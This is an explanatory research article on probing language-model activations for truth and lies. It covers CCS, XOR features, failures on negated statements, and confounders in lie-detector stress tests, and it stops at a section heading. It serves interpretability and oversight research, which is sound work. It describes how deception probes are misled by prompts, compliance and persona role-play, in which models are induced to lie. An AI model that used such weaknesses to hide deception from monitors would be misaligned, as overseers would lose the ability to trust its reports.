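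Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7 percent for logistic regression trained with labels. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

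### A random word passes the same test

The CCS loss depends only on how p⁺ and p⁻ relate within each pair, and properties other than truth can also give a low loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes/no feature of the questions yields a probe with zero loss. Suppose half the prompts end in the word "banana" and the rest in "shed". The table gives the loss of four probes, using a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

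| The probe gives probability 1 when | p⁺ and p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| the statement is true | opposite | 0 |
| the prompt ends in "banana" | equal | 1 |
| exactly one of "banana" and "No" appears | opposite | 0 |
| never (it always gives 0.4) | equal | 0.2 |

The third probe is the XOR of the random word and the stated answer. CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which turns this probe into a perfect detector of "banana". Truth is also an XOR with the stated answer, because a statement in a contrast pair is true when exactly one of "the correct answer is Yes" and "the stated answer is No" holds. The loss is therefore no lower for truth than for the random word.

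Farquhar and colleagues tried this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. When they added "banana" or "shed" to the reviews at random, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the activations did contain information about sentiment.

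A more realistic version added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and the unsupervised methods learned Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether Alice's word matches the answer at the end of the prompt, so this result may not show that the model represents what Alice believes. Matching is the negation of XOR, and it has an obvious use in a model that predicts people will repeat an expert's view, while the XOR of "banana" and "No" has no obvious use.

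One of the other unsupervised methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the directions along which data vary most. It uses only the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair, without the consistency rule, yet its predictions largely agreed with those of CCS. This suggests that the consistency rule contributes little and that both methods find whatever is most salient. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a 2024 paper on improving CCS, notes that once normalisation has removed the effect of the last word, the next most salient feature may not be knowledge.

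These results were puzzling because a linear probe can read an XOR only if the activations have a direction for it. The theorem proves that a suitable probe exists, but not that it is linear. Marks objected that a probe for "banana" alone would have a high loss. Rohin Shah, who worked on the Chinchilla experiments, replied that the probes had learned the XOR, which the model had stored along a separate direction. The PCA result also suggests this. Both activations in a pair contain "banana" equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it. An XOR component has opposite signs in the two activations, so the subtraction doubles it.

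Shah also suggested why a model might store XORs. If features a and b and their XOR each have a direction, a later layer can compute any yes/no function of a and b with a weighted sum. Three weights and a constant are enough to give each of the four combinations of a and b any score.

### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Marks tested the claim on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. The dataset had 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and a negated version of each. Marks put the name "Alice" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob" in front of the rest. Marks took the activations from layer 14 at the final full stop and trained the probes on 80 percent of the statements.

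The model has no reason to compute whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears in this text, yet a linear probe for that XOR was perfect or nearly perfect on the remaining statements. Marks then split the statements into negated and unnegated groups and subtracted each group's average from its members, much as CCS does with "Yes" and "No". Linear probes could no longer detect "not" but could still detect the XOR. The result was similar when the name came at the end, and when the text was random except for a final "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

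If each activation were the sum of one fixed vector for the name, another for the presence or absence of "not", and a remainder unrelated to either, a linear probe could reach at most 75 percent accuracy, as in the lamp example. Accuracy in LLaMA is nearly perfect, so the name must change how the activation encodes "not".

As a control, Marks shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which keeps their overall statistics but destroys what the model has learned. Probes could still read the name and "not" separately, because each word still had its own fixed input vector, but the XOR probe's accuracy no longer exceeded 75 percent. Whether a probe can read the XOR therefore seems to depend on training, not just on the network's size and shape.

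That control had a flaw. Some probes scored well below 50 percent on the shuffled network, though a probe that had found nothing should score about 50 percent. The cause was probably the small dataset, in which any accidental pattern in the training set is reversed in the test set. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true, and the training set happens to include all five true ones and three false ones. A probe may learn to associate "India" with truth, but both India statements left for testing are false.

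With 2,400 training statements and 5,120 coordinates, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, so only the test scores count as evidence. The flaw lowers these scores, so it cannot explain near-perfect accuracy on the XOR. Random error cannot explain it either, because with 600 test statements, a true accuracy of 75 percent would rarely produce a score more than four points away. But the flaw could have hidden a weak XOR signal in the shuffled network. Marks reran the experiment with 10,000 inputs, mainly to check the low scores. The rerun was a poor test of XORs because one of the two separate features was hard to read.

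The result did not clearly carry over to another model. A researcher with access to an unnamed company's internal model put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon reviews. Probes for the name and for the sentiment each scored over 90 percent, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75 percent, depending on the layer. Two separate features are enough to produce that score, so it is not evidence of an XOR direction. The researcher called the result preliminary, and the test used a different model and different features from Marks's. Sentiment depends on a whole review, whereas "Alice" and "not" are single words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a 2026 review, warns that evidence of a linear direction for one feature does not justify assuming one for another, which applies to XORs too.

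### How an XOR direction can mislead a probe

If XOR directions are common, they can make probes for ordinary features less reliable. Suppose an engineer trains a probe for a, such as "the statement is true", on data where an unrelated feature b, such as "the statement is about geography", is always false. Whenever b is false, a and a XOR b have the same value, so the training data doesn't separate them and the probe learns a mixture of both.

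To see how much this matters, let a and b each equal +1 when true and −1 when false, and let x = −ab, which is +1 when exactly one of them is true. Suppose the activation stores the three along perpendicular directions:

h = (a, b, s x)

Here s is the relative salience of the XOR, meaning how far activations vary along its direction compared with the direction for a. In the training data x = a, so the two classes differ along (1, 0, s), and this is the direction the probe learns. Its score, leaving out the constant, is

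a + s²x = (1 + s²) a when b is false

a + s²x = (1 − s²) a when b is true

When b changes, the probe therefore keeps this fraction of its margin:

(1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

A smaller margin lowers accuracy only if noise is large enough to overcome it. The last column assumes equal Gaussian noise in every direction and a probe that was 99 percent accurate in training.

| Relative salience of the XOR | Margin kept | Accuracy after b changes |
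|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 98.9% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 91.9% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −60% | 8.1% |

At equal salience the probe falls to chance, and if the XOR is more salient than the feature, the probe is usually wrong. An XOR with a fifth of the feature's salience does almost no harm, but several weak XORs can add up. If n unrelated features change between training and use, and the XOR of each with the feature a has salience s, the fraction of the margin that remains is (1 − ns²)/(1 + ns²). With s = 0.1, ten such features reduce the margin to 82 percent, and a hundred reduce it to zero.

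Probes often work on data somewhat different from their training data, so XORs cannot usually be as salient as the features they combine. In Marks's experiment, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, although probes transferred less well from unnegated to negated statements. The model's activations varied most along a direction related to "not", and the name appeared along the third most variable direction. The XOR of the two became visible only from about the sixth direction onwards.

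More varied training data also helps. Suppose the XOR is as salient as a, but b is true in a tenth of the training examples, whatever the value of a. A probe that uses the difference between the class averages gives the XOR a weight of 0.8 instead of 1. Its score when b is true is 0.2a, which is small but has the right sign. If b is true half the time, the XOR gets no weight.

Shah regarded this as an ordinary spurious correlation, since a and the XOR are perfectly correlated in the training data. Marks agreed that one could describe it that way but thought the problem was much harder to fix. An engineer can balance a dataset for features that seem likely to matter, but not for every feature the model might combine with truth.

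### Why a model might have XOR directions

One proposed explanation is interference. Suppose the model writes feature a along a vector v, but b slightly changes how it does so, adding δ when b is true and subtracting it when b is false. If b has a vector u of its own, the activation is

a(v + bδ) + bu = av + bu + abδ

The last term is an XOR direction that the model never needed. This interference could happen in attention layers, where a component that carries information about both features has a limited amount of attention to divide between them. It would also explain the low salience, because δ is only a small change to v. If interference is the cause, small models should also have at least a faint XOR. In the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M, one group found that an XOR probe exceeded 75 percent accuracy only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

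XORs might also appear because a network repeatedly mixes its inputs and applies nonlinear functions to them. Brains seem to do something similar. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, describes mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to combinations of task variables. It cites recordings from the prefrontal cortex that simulated neurons could not match when each responded to a single variable. Marks's shuffled network counts against the mixing explanation, since it mixed its inputs too. But another researcher built random ten-layer networks and found that XORs became readable when the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained language models often store information redundantly, so shuffling may have removed the redundancy that random mixing needs to produce readable XORs.

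Marks leaned towards a third possibility, that probes combine many useful features which happen to correlate with a AND b. A model has good reason to detect "Michael" followed by "Jordan", for example, and with a and b equal to 1 for true and 0 for false,

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

so a detector for the pair makes the XOR readable as well. Marks was not satisfied with this either. Near-perfect accuracy would require either many features related to the conjunction of "Alice" and "not" or a few with very little noise, and it is hard to think of any.

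Finally, the model may compute XORs because they are sometimes useful. Early layers have no information about which combinations later layers will use, so computing many of them in advance could help. Shah noted that an XOR with "not" is a plausible candidate, because "not" reverses the truth of a statement. The XOR of "true" and "banana" is less obviously useful, but a model that had learned to compute XORs indiscriminately would produce it too.

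Shah thought that interference and usefulness probably both contributed, and that both imply a difference between basic and derived features. The model computes a basic feature because it helps with prediction, so it represents that feature strongly. A derived feature is a by-product or is only occasionally useful, so it is represented more weakly, and an XOR of three features should be weaker still. Logic alone does not determine which features are basic. In the city dataset, the truth of a sentence is the XOR of "the city is outside the named country" and "the sentence lacks the word 'not'", yet truth may well be a basic feature.

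Marks asked how one could find the basic features without already knowing what the model uses. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) proposes treating a list of features as a dictionary and judging it by its number of entries and the largest number needed to describe any one input, with lower numbers being better. If the true features occur in varied enough combinations, any other efficient dictionary needs at least twice as many entries for some input. Applying this to LLaMA would still require finding a dictionary that describes its activations well.

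### How many XORs can fit

The strongest form of Marks's hypothesis was that whenever a model has directions for two features, it also has one for their XOR. Applying this rule repeatedly would give a direction for the XOR of any set of features. Twenty features have 190 pairwise XORs, but more than a million XORs in total. Marks worried that a search for the model's beliefs would then turn up too many candidates to check. Features such as "true according to Alice" can also be mistaken for the model's beliefs, but there might be few enough of those to check one by one.

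The strongest form of the claim, that all XORs of a model's features are linearly readable, cannot hold for many features. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that if N yes/no features can occur in every combination, making all their XORs linearly readable takes at least about 2^(N/2) coordinates. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 coordinates, which allows at most 24 such features. The model surely represents far more than that, so most of the larger XORs must be missing or readable only on some inputs.

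Pairwise XORs are less demanding. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how many coordinates a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. They assume the activation is a sum of one fixed vector per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. The number depends on how the next layer, or a researcher, reads the features. The counts here omit constant factors.

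| Method of reading | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Any method, including nonlinear ones | k log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear probes | k² log m are enough, and at least k² log(m/k) / log k are necessary |

Linear reading needs more coordinates because every active feature interferes slightly with the probes for the others. If k features are active and each contributes an error of up to μ, the total can reach kμ, so μ must shrink as k grows. Storing m vectors with overlaps no larger than μ takes about log m / μ² coordinates, which gives the factor of k². Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the number of coordinates that linear probes need. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. Garg and colleagues also prove nearly the same lower bound for yes/no features when a probe only has to put each case on the correct side of a threshold.

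XORs fit badly into this scheme because many of them are true at once. With 1,000 features, ten of them active, each active feature differs from all 990 inactive ones, so 9,900 pairwise XORs are true. Only 45 pairs have both features active, so a network can save space by storing the ANDs instead. A probe can then compute each XOR with the formula above. Adding the ANDs raises the number of active features from 10 to 55 and the total from 1,000 to 500,500, so k² log m grows by a factor of about 57. A network may need less space than this suggests, because the bound covers every possible set of 55 active features, not just the sets that ten features and their pairs can produce.

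In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to do almost exactly this. The network had 100 on/off inputs, three of them on at a time, and had to make the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs linearly readable from 1,000 neurons. It learned to connect every neuron to every input with one of two weights, roughly 0.1 and −0.25, in no apparent pattern, rather than assigning neurons to particular pairs. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, one for each combination of weights. The table shows each group's approximate output, ignoring the other 98 inputs.

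| First input | Second input | P: both weights 0.1 | Q: only the first 0.1 | R: only the second 0.1 | S: both −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| off | on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| on | off | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weighted sum of the four columns can produce any function of the two inputs:

AND = 4P − 4Q − 4R + 4S

XOR = (20/3)(Q + R − 2S)

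first input = 4P + (8/3)Q − 4R − (8/3)S

A probe can read the XOR even though nobody trained the network to compute it. But reading it takes larger weights than reading an input, about 2.4 times as large when measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so Newgas argues that a probe will tend to learn the basic feature when both fit the training data. The table supports this. Suppose the groups are of equal size, and a probe for the first input is trained on the difference between class averages with the second input always off. When the second input comes on, the probe keeps 70 percent of its margin and still classifies every case correctly.

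This shows how XORs could be both readable and mostly harmless, but training explicitly rewarded the network for computing ANDs, and it remains unclear what would lead LLaMA to compute the AND of "Alice" and "not". The circuit also depends on few inputs being on at once. With ten or more on, training increasingly produced cruder solutions, some of which just added the two inputs, and no linear probe can recover an XOR from a sum.

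## Why truth probes fail on negated statements

A language model has good reason to work out whether a sentence containing "not" is true, and the answer is an XOR. Let the association a be +1 if a city and a country go together and −1 if they don't. Let the polarity p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. If t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, then

t = ap

| Sentence | Association a | Polarity p | Truth t |
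|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If all four kinds of sentence are equally common, every pairwise correlation in the table is zero, as with the staircase lamp. In a dataset of affirmative sentences, however, p is always +1, so t = a and a probe for association is also a perfect probe for truth. On negated sentences t = −a, so the same probe is always wrong.

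A model can learn associations just from which words tend to occur together. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between the truth of simple statements and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave them. It was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. For the negated versions it was −0.63 and −0.89, because France is still the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in".

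An activation may contain both association and truth. Suppose it stores them along perpendicular directions with saliences α and τ:

h = (αa, τt)

The arithmetic is the same as for misleading XOR directions, but here the XOR is the truth itself. A probe that uses the difference between the class averages of affirmative sentences keeps this fraction of its margin on negated ones:

(τ² − α²) / (τ² + α²)

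It therefore ranks negated sentences backwards if association is more salient than truth.

### Early failures

Older models made this mistake in their own predictions. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT on simple sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and on their negations, such as "A robin is not a ___". BERT always gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in the affirmative sentences, but never in the negated ones.

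Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a similar failure in probes. Following a method by Azaria and Mitchell, they trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using activations from LLaMA 30B. After training on affirmative statements about other topics, the probes correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of statements about scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 percent of their negations. A probe that used association alone would have been right on about 18 percent of the negations, so these probes probably combined association with other information. Their nonlinearity didn't help, because the training data had no negated statements and so no information about how negation affects truth.

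Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60 percent. The training data still contained about 16,000 affirmative statements. If true and false statements are balanced within each polarity, the correlation between association and truth equals the average of p, which was still about 0.93. The training data therefore did little to favor probes that track truth over probes that track association.

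### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why truth probes fail on negated statements by showing that a model's activations for true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. This subspace contains a general truth direction, which separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements, and a polarity-dependent direction, which does so for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones. They found this structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B.

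The two directions follow from the formula for h. True and false affirmative sentences differ along (α, τ), and true and false negated sentences differ along (−α, τ). Adding these two vectors leaves only the truth coordinate, and subtracting them leaves only the association coordinate. The polarity-dependent direction therefore separates sentences by association, not by whether they contain "not".

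In a summary of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger reports that a detector based on the general direction distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy. Bürger also accepts that this direction may combine other features. If one of those features were the XOR of truth and "the sentence is in French", for example, the detector could fail on French text.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the reversal in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using all four forms of each fact. A direction fitted to affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated facts. The directions that separated true from false for affirmative and negated facts had a cosine similarity of −0.415 (1 is the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). In the formula for h, this similarity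 equals (τ² − α²)/(τ² + α²), so association was about 1.6 times as salient as truth.

Vicidomini also searched for the direction along which true and false sentences differed most, without telling the algorithm which pairs were negated. This direction had a similarity of 0.959 to the polarity-dependent direction and only 0.157 to the general one. A search for truth that picked the most prominent direction would therefore have found association, much as unsupervised methods found "banana" in the film reviews.

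### How the directions change from layer to layer

Marks and Tegmark compared the directions that separate true from false city statements in LLaMA-2-13B, one for affirmative statements and one for negated statements. The two directions were opposite in early layers, perpendicular in later layers, and finally the same.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked this change through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, they trained a logistic regression probe on 1,116 affirmative statements about cities, using the activation at the final full stop. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. An engineer who tested only affirmative statements would have no reason to prefer a middle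 layer to layer 4.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variance related to truth each of Bürger's directions explained.

| Layer | Polarity-dependent direction | General direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% |
| 16 | shrinking | larger of the two |

If these shares stand in for α² and τ², the formula predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will have −58 percent of its original margin on negated statements at layer 7 and zero margin at layer 12. This fits the observed reversal and recovery, although the two directions don't explain all the variance. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

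They also say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but polarity alone cannot explain an AUROC near 0. Every sentence in the negated test set has the same polarity, so a probe that read only polarity would score 0.5. A probe that ranks true sentences below false ones has to read something that varies from sentence to sentence, such as association.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the correlation between association and truth, so a probe cannot predict truth from association alone. In a layer where truth is not yet linearly readable, such a probe would score about 0.5, and the engineer would see that it had failed. However, in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, Marks reports that adding negated city statements to the training data made LLaMA-2-13B probes somewhat worse at judging Spanish translations.

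### Is the model or the probe at fault?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that failures on negation come mainly from the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the choice of probe made almost no difference.

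Bao and colleagues set a low bar by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also tested only one layer of each model, chosen for how clearly it separated true statements from false ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found that the two directions were about equally strong at that layer in the instruction-tuned version, so some of the failures that Bao and colleagues attribute to the model might disappear a few layers later.

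But layer choice probably doesn't explain the whole difference between models. Bao and colleagues probed the 70B models at layer 33 of 80, about the same relative depth as layer 12 of 32, and the probes did better. Marks and Tegmark found a similar effect of model size with statements that don't contain "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from "x is smaller than y" statements. In the 70B model, both separated in the same direction. Larger models may combine the parts of a sentence into its truth value at an earlier relative depth, but neither experiment tests this directly.

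Bao and colleagues also found that probes of Llama-3.1-8B transferred from single statements to pairs joined by "and" or "or", with higher scores for "and" on three of the six topics. This is weaker evidence that the probes detect truth than success on negation would be, because "and" and "or" don't reverse the relation between association and truth as negation does. A probe that simply adds the associations of two affirmative statements, each 1 or −1, would give the pair a score of 2, 0 or −2. An "and" sentence is true only at 2, and an "or" sentence is false only at −2, so the probe would have a perfect AUROC on both.

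### Evidence that models compute the interaction

If a probe trained on affirmative statements also sorts negated ones correctly, the model must already have combined association with polarity. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on such a combination. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA". The models had to say whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. The events are invented, so the models cannot rely on remembered associations. When both sentences describe the same event, the claim is true if their polarities match and false if they differ, so the answer is the product of the two polarities.

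Doan and colleagues looked for 64 directions in the activation that carry this product. They then replaced the part of one prompt's activation along those directions with the corresponding part from another prompt. When they did this at the last token of the claim, the product correctly predicted whether the answer would change in at least 99.8 percent of cases. This held both when the prompts differed in one polarity, which should reverse the answer, and when they differed in both, which should not. Directions that carried the polarity of only one sentence would have failed one of these tests. The same directions also worked for other forms of negation, including "never" and "failed to", without further training.

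The polarities of the individual sentences were easiest to isolate at the end of the claim. They were much harder to isolate by the point where the model had to answer, but their product was still clear. This order resembles the change from association to truth in Llama. When both sentences describe the same event, the product matches the final answer, so the directions may represent the model's decision rather than a separate comparison of polarities. When Doan and colleagues copied the product from a prompt about mismatched events, an answer that should have stayed the same did so at most 13.5 percent of the time. Only three of the seven small models they tried scored above 85 percent on all the behavioural tests.

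A probe's failure on negated statements is poor evidence that the model misunderstands them. At layer 7 of Llama, a probe trained on affirmative statements would tend to label "Paris is not in Australia" as false, although later layers represent it as true. An auditor who treated that label as the model's belief would wrongly conclude that the model believes the sentence is false, or that it is lying if it asserts the sentence.

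### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

A statement about a count can switch between true and false without being negated. Adding a German city to a list makes "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" true if the list had one before, and false if it had two. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for such statements were almost perfect on lists of two cities, where it is enough to check that both are in the country. Performance dropped with three cities. On lists of five, a probe scored about 0.8 even when trained on lists of that length, and 0.57 when trained on lists of two.

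The truth of equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", became readable only in later layers. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Poulis and colleagues found the same limits on counting and arithmetic in the other three models they tested, which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They did not examine the models' answers, and the harder statements were also longer, so it is unclear whether the probes or the models failed.

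Instructions also change truth directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements, and probes trained on bare statements became much less accurate at some layers. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Without the word "Answer", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements, so the question alone did not cause the change. Replacing the question with an unrelated sentence while keeping "Answer:" at the end also shifted the directions, but by less.

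Instructions also improved some transfers. At layer 25, they raised the average AUROC of probes trained on one-operation arithmetic from 0.96 to 1.0 on simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and".

Other statements in the prompt can also affect a probe's output. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put a supporting premise, either affirmed or negated, before a statement. A consistent probe should never give the statement a higher probability after the negated premise than after the affirmed one. The probes made consistency errors, and the kind of error depended on the layer, the model and the data.

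## Stress tests of lie detectors

A probe could perfectly distinguish true statements from false ones and still be a poor lie detector, because a model lies when what it asserts differs from what it believes. The table shows the four cases for the statement that a street is wet.

| | Asserts that the street is wet | Asserts that the street is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that it is wet | honest | lie |
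| Believes that it is dry | lie | honest |

As with the staircase lamp, neither variable alone identifies a lie if the four cases are equally common. The actual state of the street doesn't identify one either. A model that wrongly believes the street is dry is lying if it says the street is wet, even though the statement is true.

Test sets usually leave out cases where the model's beliefs are false. Von Klinski and colleagues, for example, kept only questions that the model answers correctly by default. The model's beliefs then match the facts, so every lie is a false statement and a truth probe can serve as a lie detector. But the false replies in such data also tend to differ from the true ones in other ways. The model may have been told to deceive, or the false reply may be one it would rarely give. A probe may track these confounders instead of the lie.

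### Fifteen personas and three confounders

To find out what existing probes track, von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer questions as people with false beliefs. The 15 personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*. Each model gave one honest and one false answer to each of 1,486 questions, for a total of 8,916 responses. A false answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the persona. This definition is broader than the everyday one, since an actor's lines are not lies. They chose it because users see the same false content either way.

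The model gave the honest answers under an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones under a persona prompt, so a probe could score perfectly just by recognising the prompt. In a second version of the dataset, both answers therefore follow the same persona prompt. The honest answer now breaks character, and the model is less likely to give it than the false one.

Three smaller tests each set truth against one possible confounder:

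- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a correct one. After 16 rounds, nearly all of them answered wrongly, the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one in every test case.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt states that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
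- **Compliance.** The prompt demands a number in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives the AUROCs of seven linear probes of Llama 3.3 70B at ranking correct answers above false ones.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
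|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
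| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on compliance. The exception, which scored 0.956, used the model's activations for "Yes" and "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?". That score is hardly a success, because the same probe scored 0.196 with separate prompts and 0.000 on persona belief.

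The drop under the shared persona prompt seems to depend more on the direction of the confounders than on the mismatch between prompt and answer. One of the two answers now follows a prompt that did not produce it, and probes might work badly on such text. But the same kind of mismatch arises when both answers follow the ordinary assistant prompt, and in that test von Klinski and colleagues found that the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991.

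### What fixed the probe

The new probe is still a weighted sum of coordinates. Its training data consist of true and false facts, their negations, and forced-opposite questions, which require the model to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is instructed to always answer "No" and asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. Here "Yes" counts as honest, although it violates the instruction and the model gives it a probability below 1 percent.

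We can explain why this helps with the same arithmetic as for negated statements, replacing association with compliance. If the true answer always complies with the prompt in training, a probe that uses the difference between class averages ranks answers backwards on the compliance test whenever compliance is more salient than truth. If a third of the training examples are forced-opposite, the weight on compliance falls by two thirds, and the ranking reverses only if compliance is at least 1.7 times as salient as truth. Logistic regression, which von Klinski and colleagues used, can do even better because compliance gives the wrong label on a third of the examples.

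They also changed the probe one step at a time, keeping the same topics throughout.

| Version | Same persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, activation from the end of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Activation from the marker that ends the model's turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Facts in chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement on personas came from taking the activation at a different token. The forced-opposite questions account for the remaining rise from 0.885 to 0.975 and for the whole change on compliance. The fault was therefore largely in the training data and partly in the choice of token, not in the use of a linear probe. The persona score is stronger evidence than the perfect compliance score, because the probe had no training on role-play, while its training data opposed truth and compliance in much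 the same way as the test did.

Its lowest scores under the shared prompt were for two fictional characters, a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books (0.892) and the *Star Trek* citizen (0.894). In Gemma 3 27B, the wizard's score fell to 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn so much about these fictional worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

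Compliance can't explain every failure on personas either. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt had the lowest compliance score in the first table, 0.032, yet it did better than any other earlier probe under the shared persona prompt. Probes trained the same way scored 0.989 on compliance in Gemma 3 and 0.355 in Gemma 4 31B, so a result for one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

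### Passing each test separately

In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on both likelihood and persona belief, and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 with separate prompts for the two answers, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are probably further confounders to find. Another possibility is that the known ones add up. Suppose a probe's score is

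score = t + 0.6c + 0.6m

where t is +1 for a true answer, c is +1 for one that complies with the prompt, m is +1 for the more likely of the two answers, and each is −1 otherwise. If compliance opposes truth and the two answers are equally likely, the true answer scores 0.4 and the false one −0.4, so the probe passes. It also passes if only likelihood opposes truth. If both do, as under the persona prompt, the true answer scores −0.2 and the false one 0.2, and the ranking reverses. This needs no unknown confounder and no interaction, only two known ones at once.

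The individual tests may not isolate single confounders well enough to support this explanation, though. In the quiz, the wrong answer is more likely and also earns a point, so likelihood and something close to compliance both oppose truth, yet the probe still passed. Role-play may also change what the probe measures. The probe uses activations from the model's answer to "Did you lie?", and a model playing a flat-earther might treat "the Earth is round" as the lie. The Nora test would miss this effect if it appears only when the model acts out a persona. Tests that set exactly two confounders against truth, with and without a persona, could help separate these explanations.

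### Training on several kinds of lie

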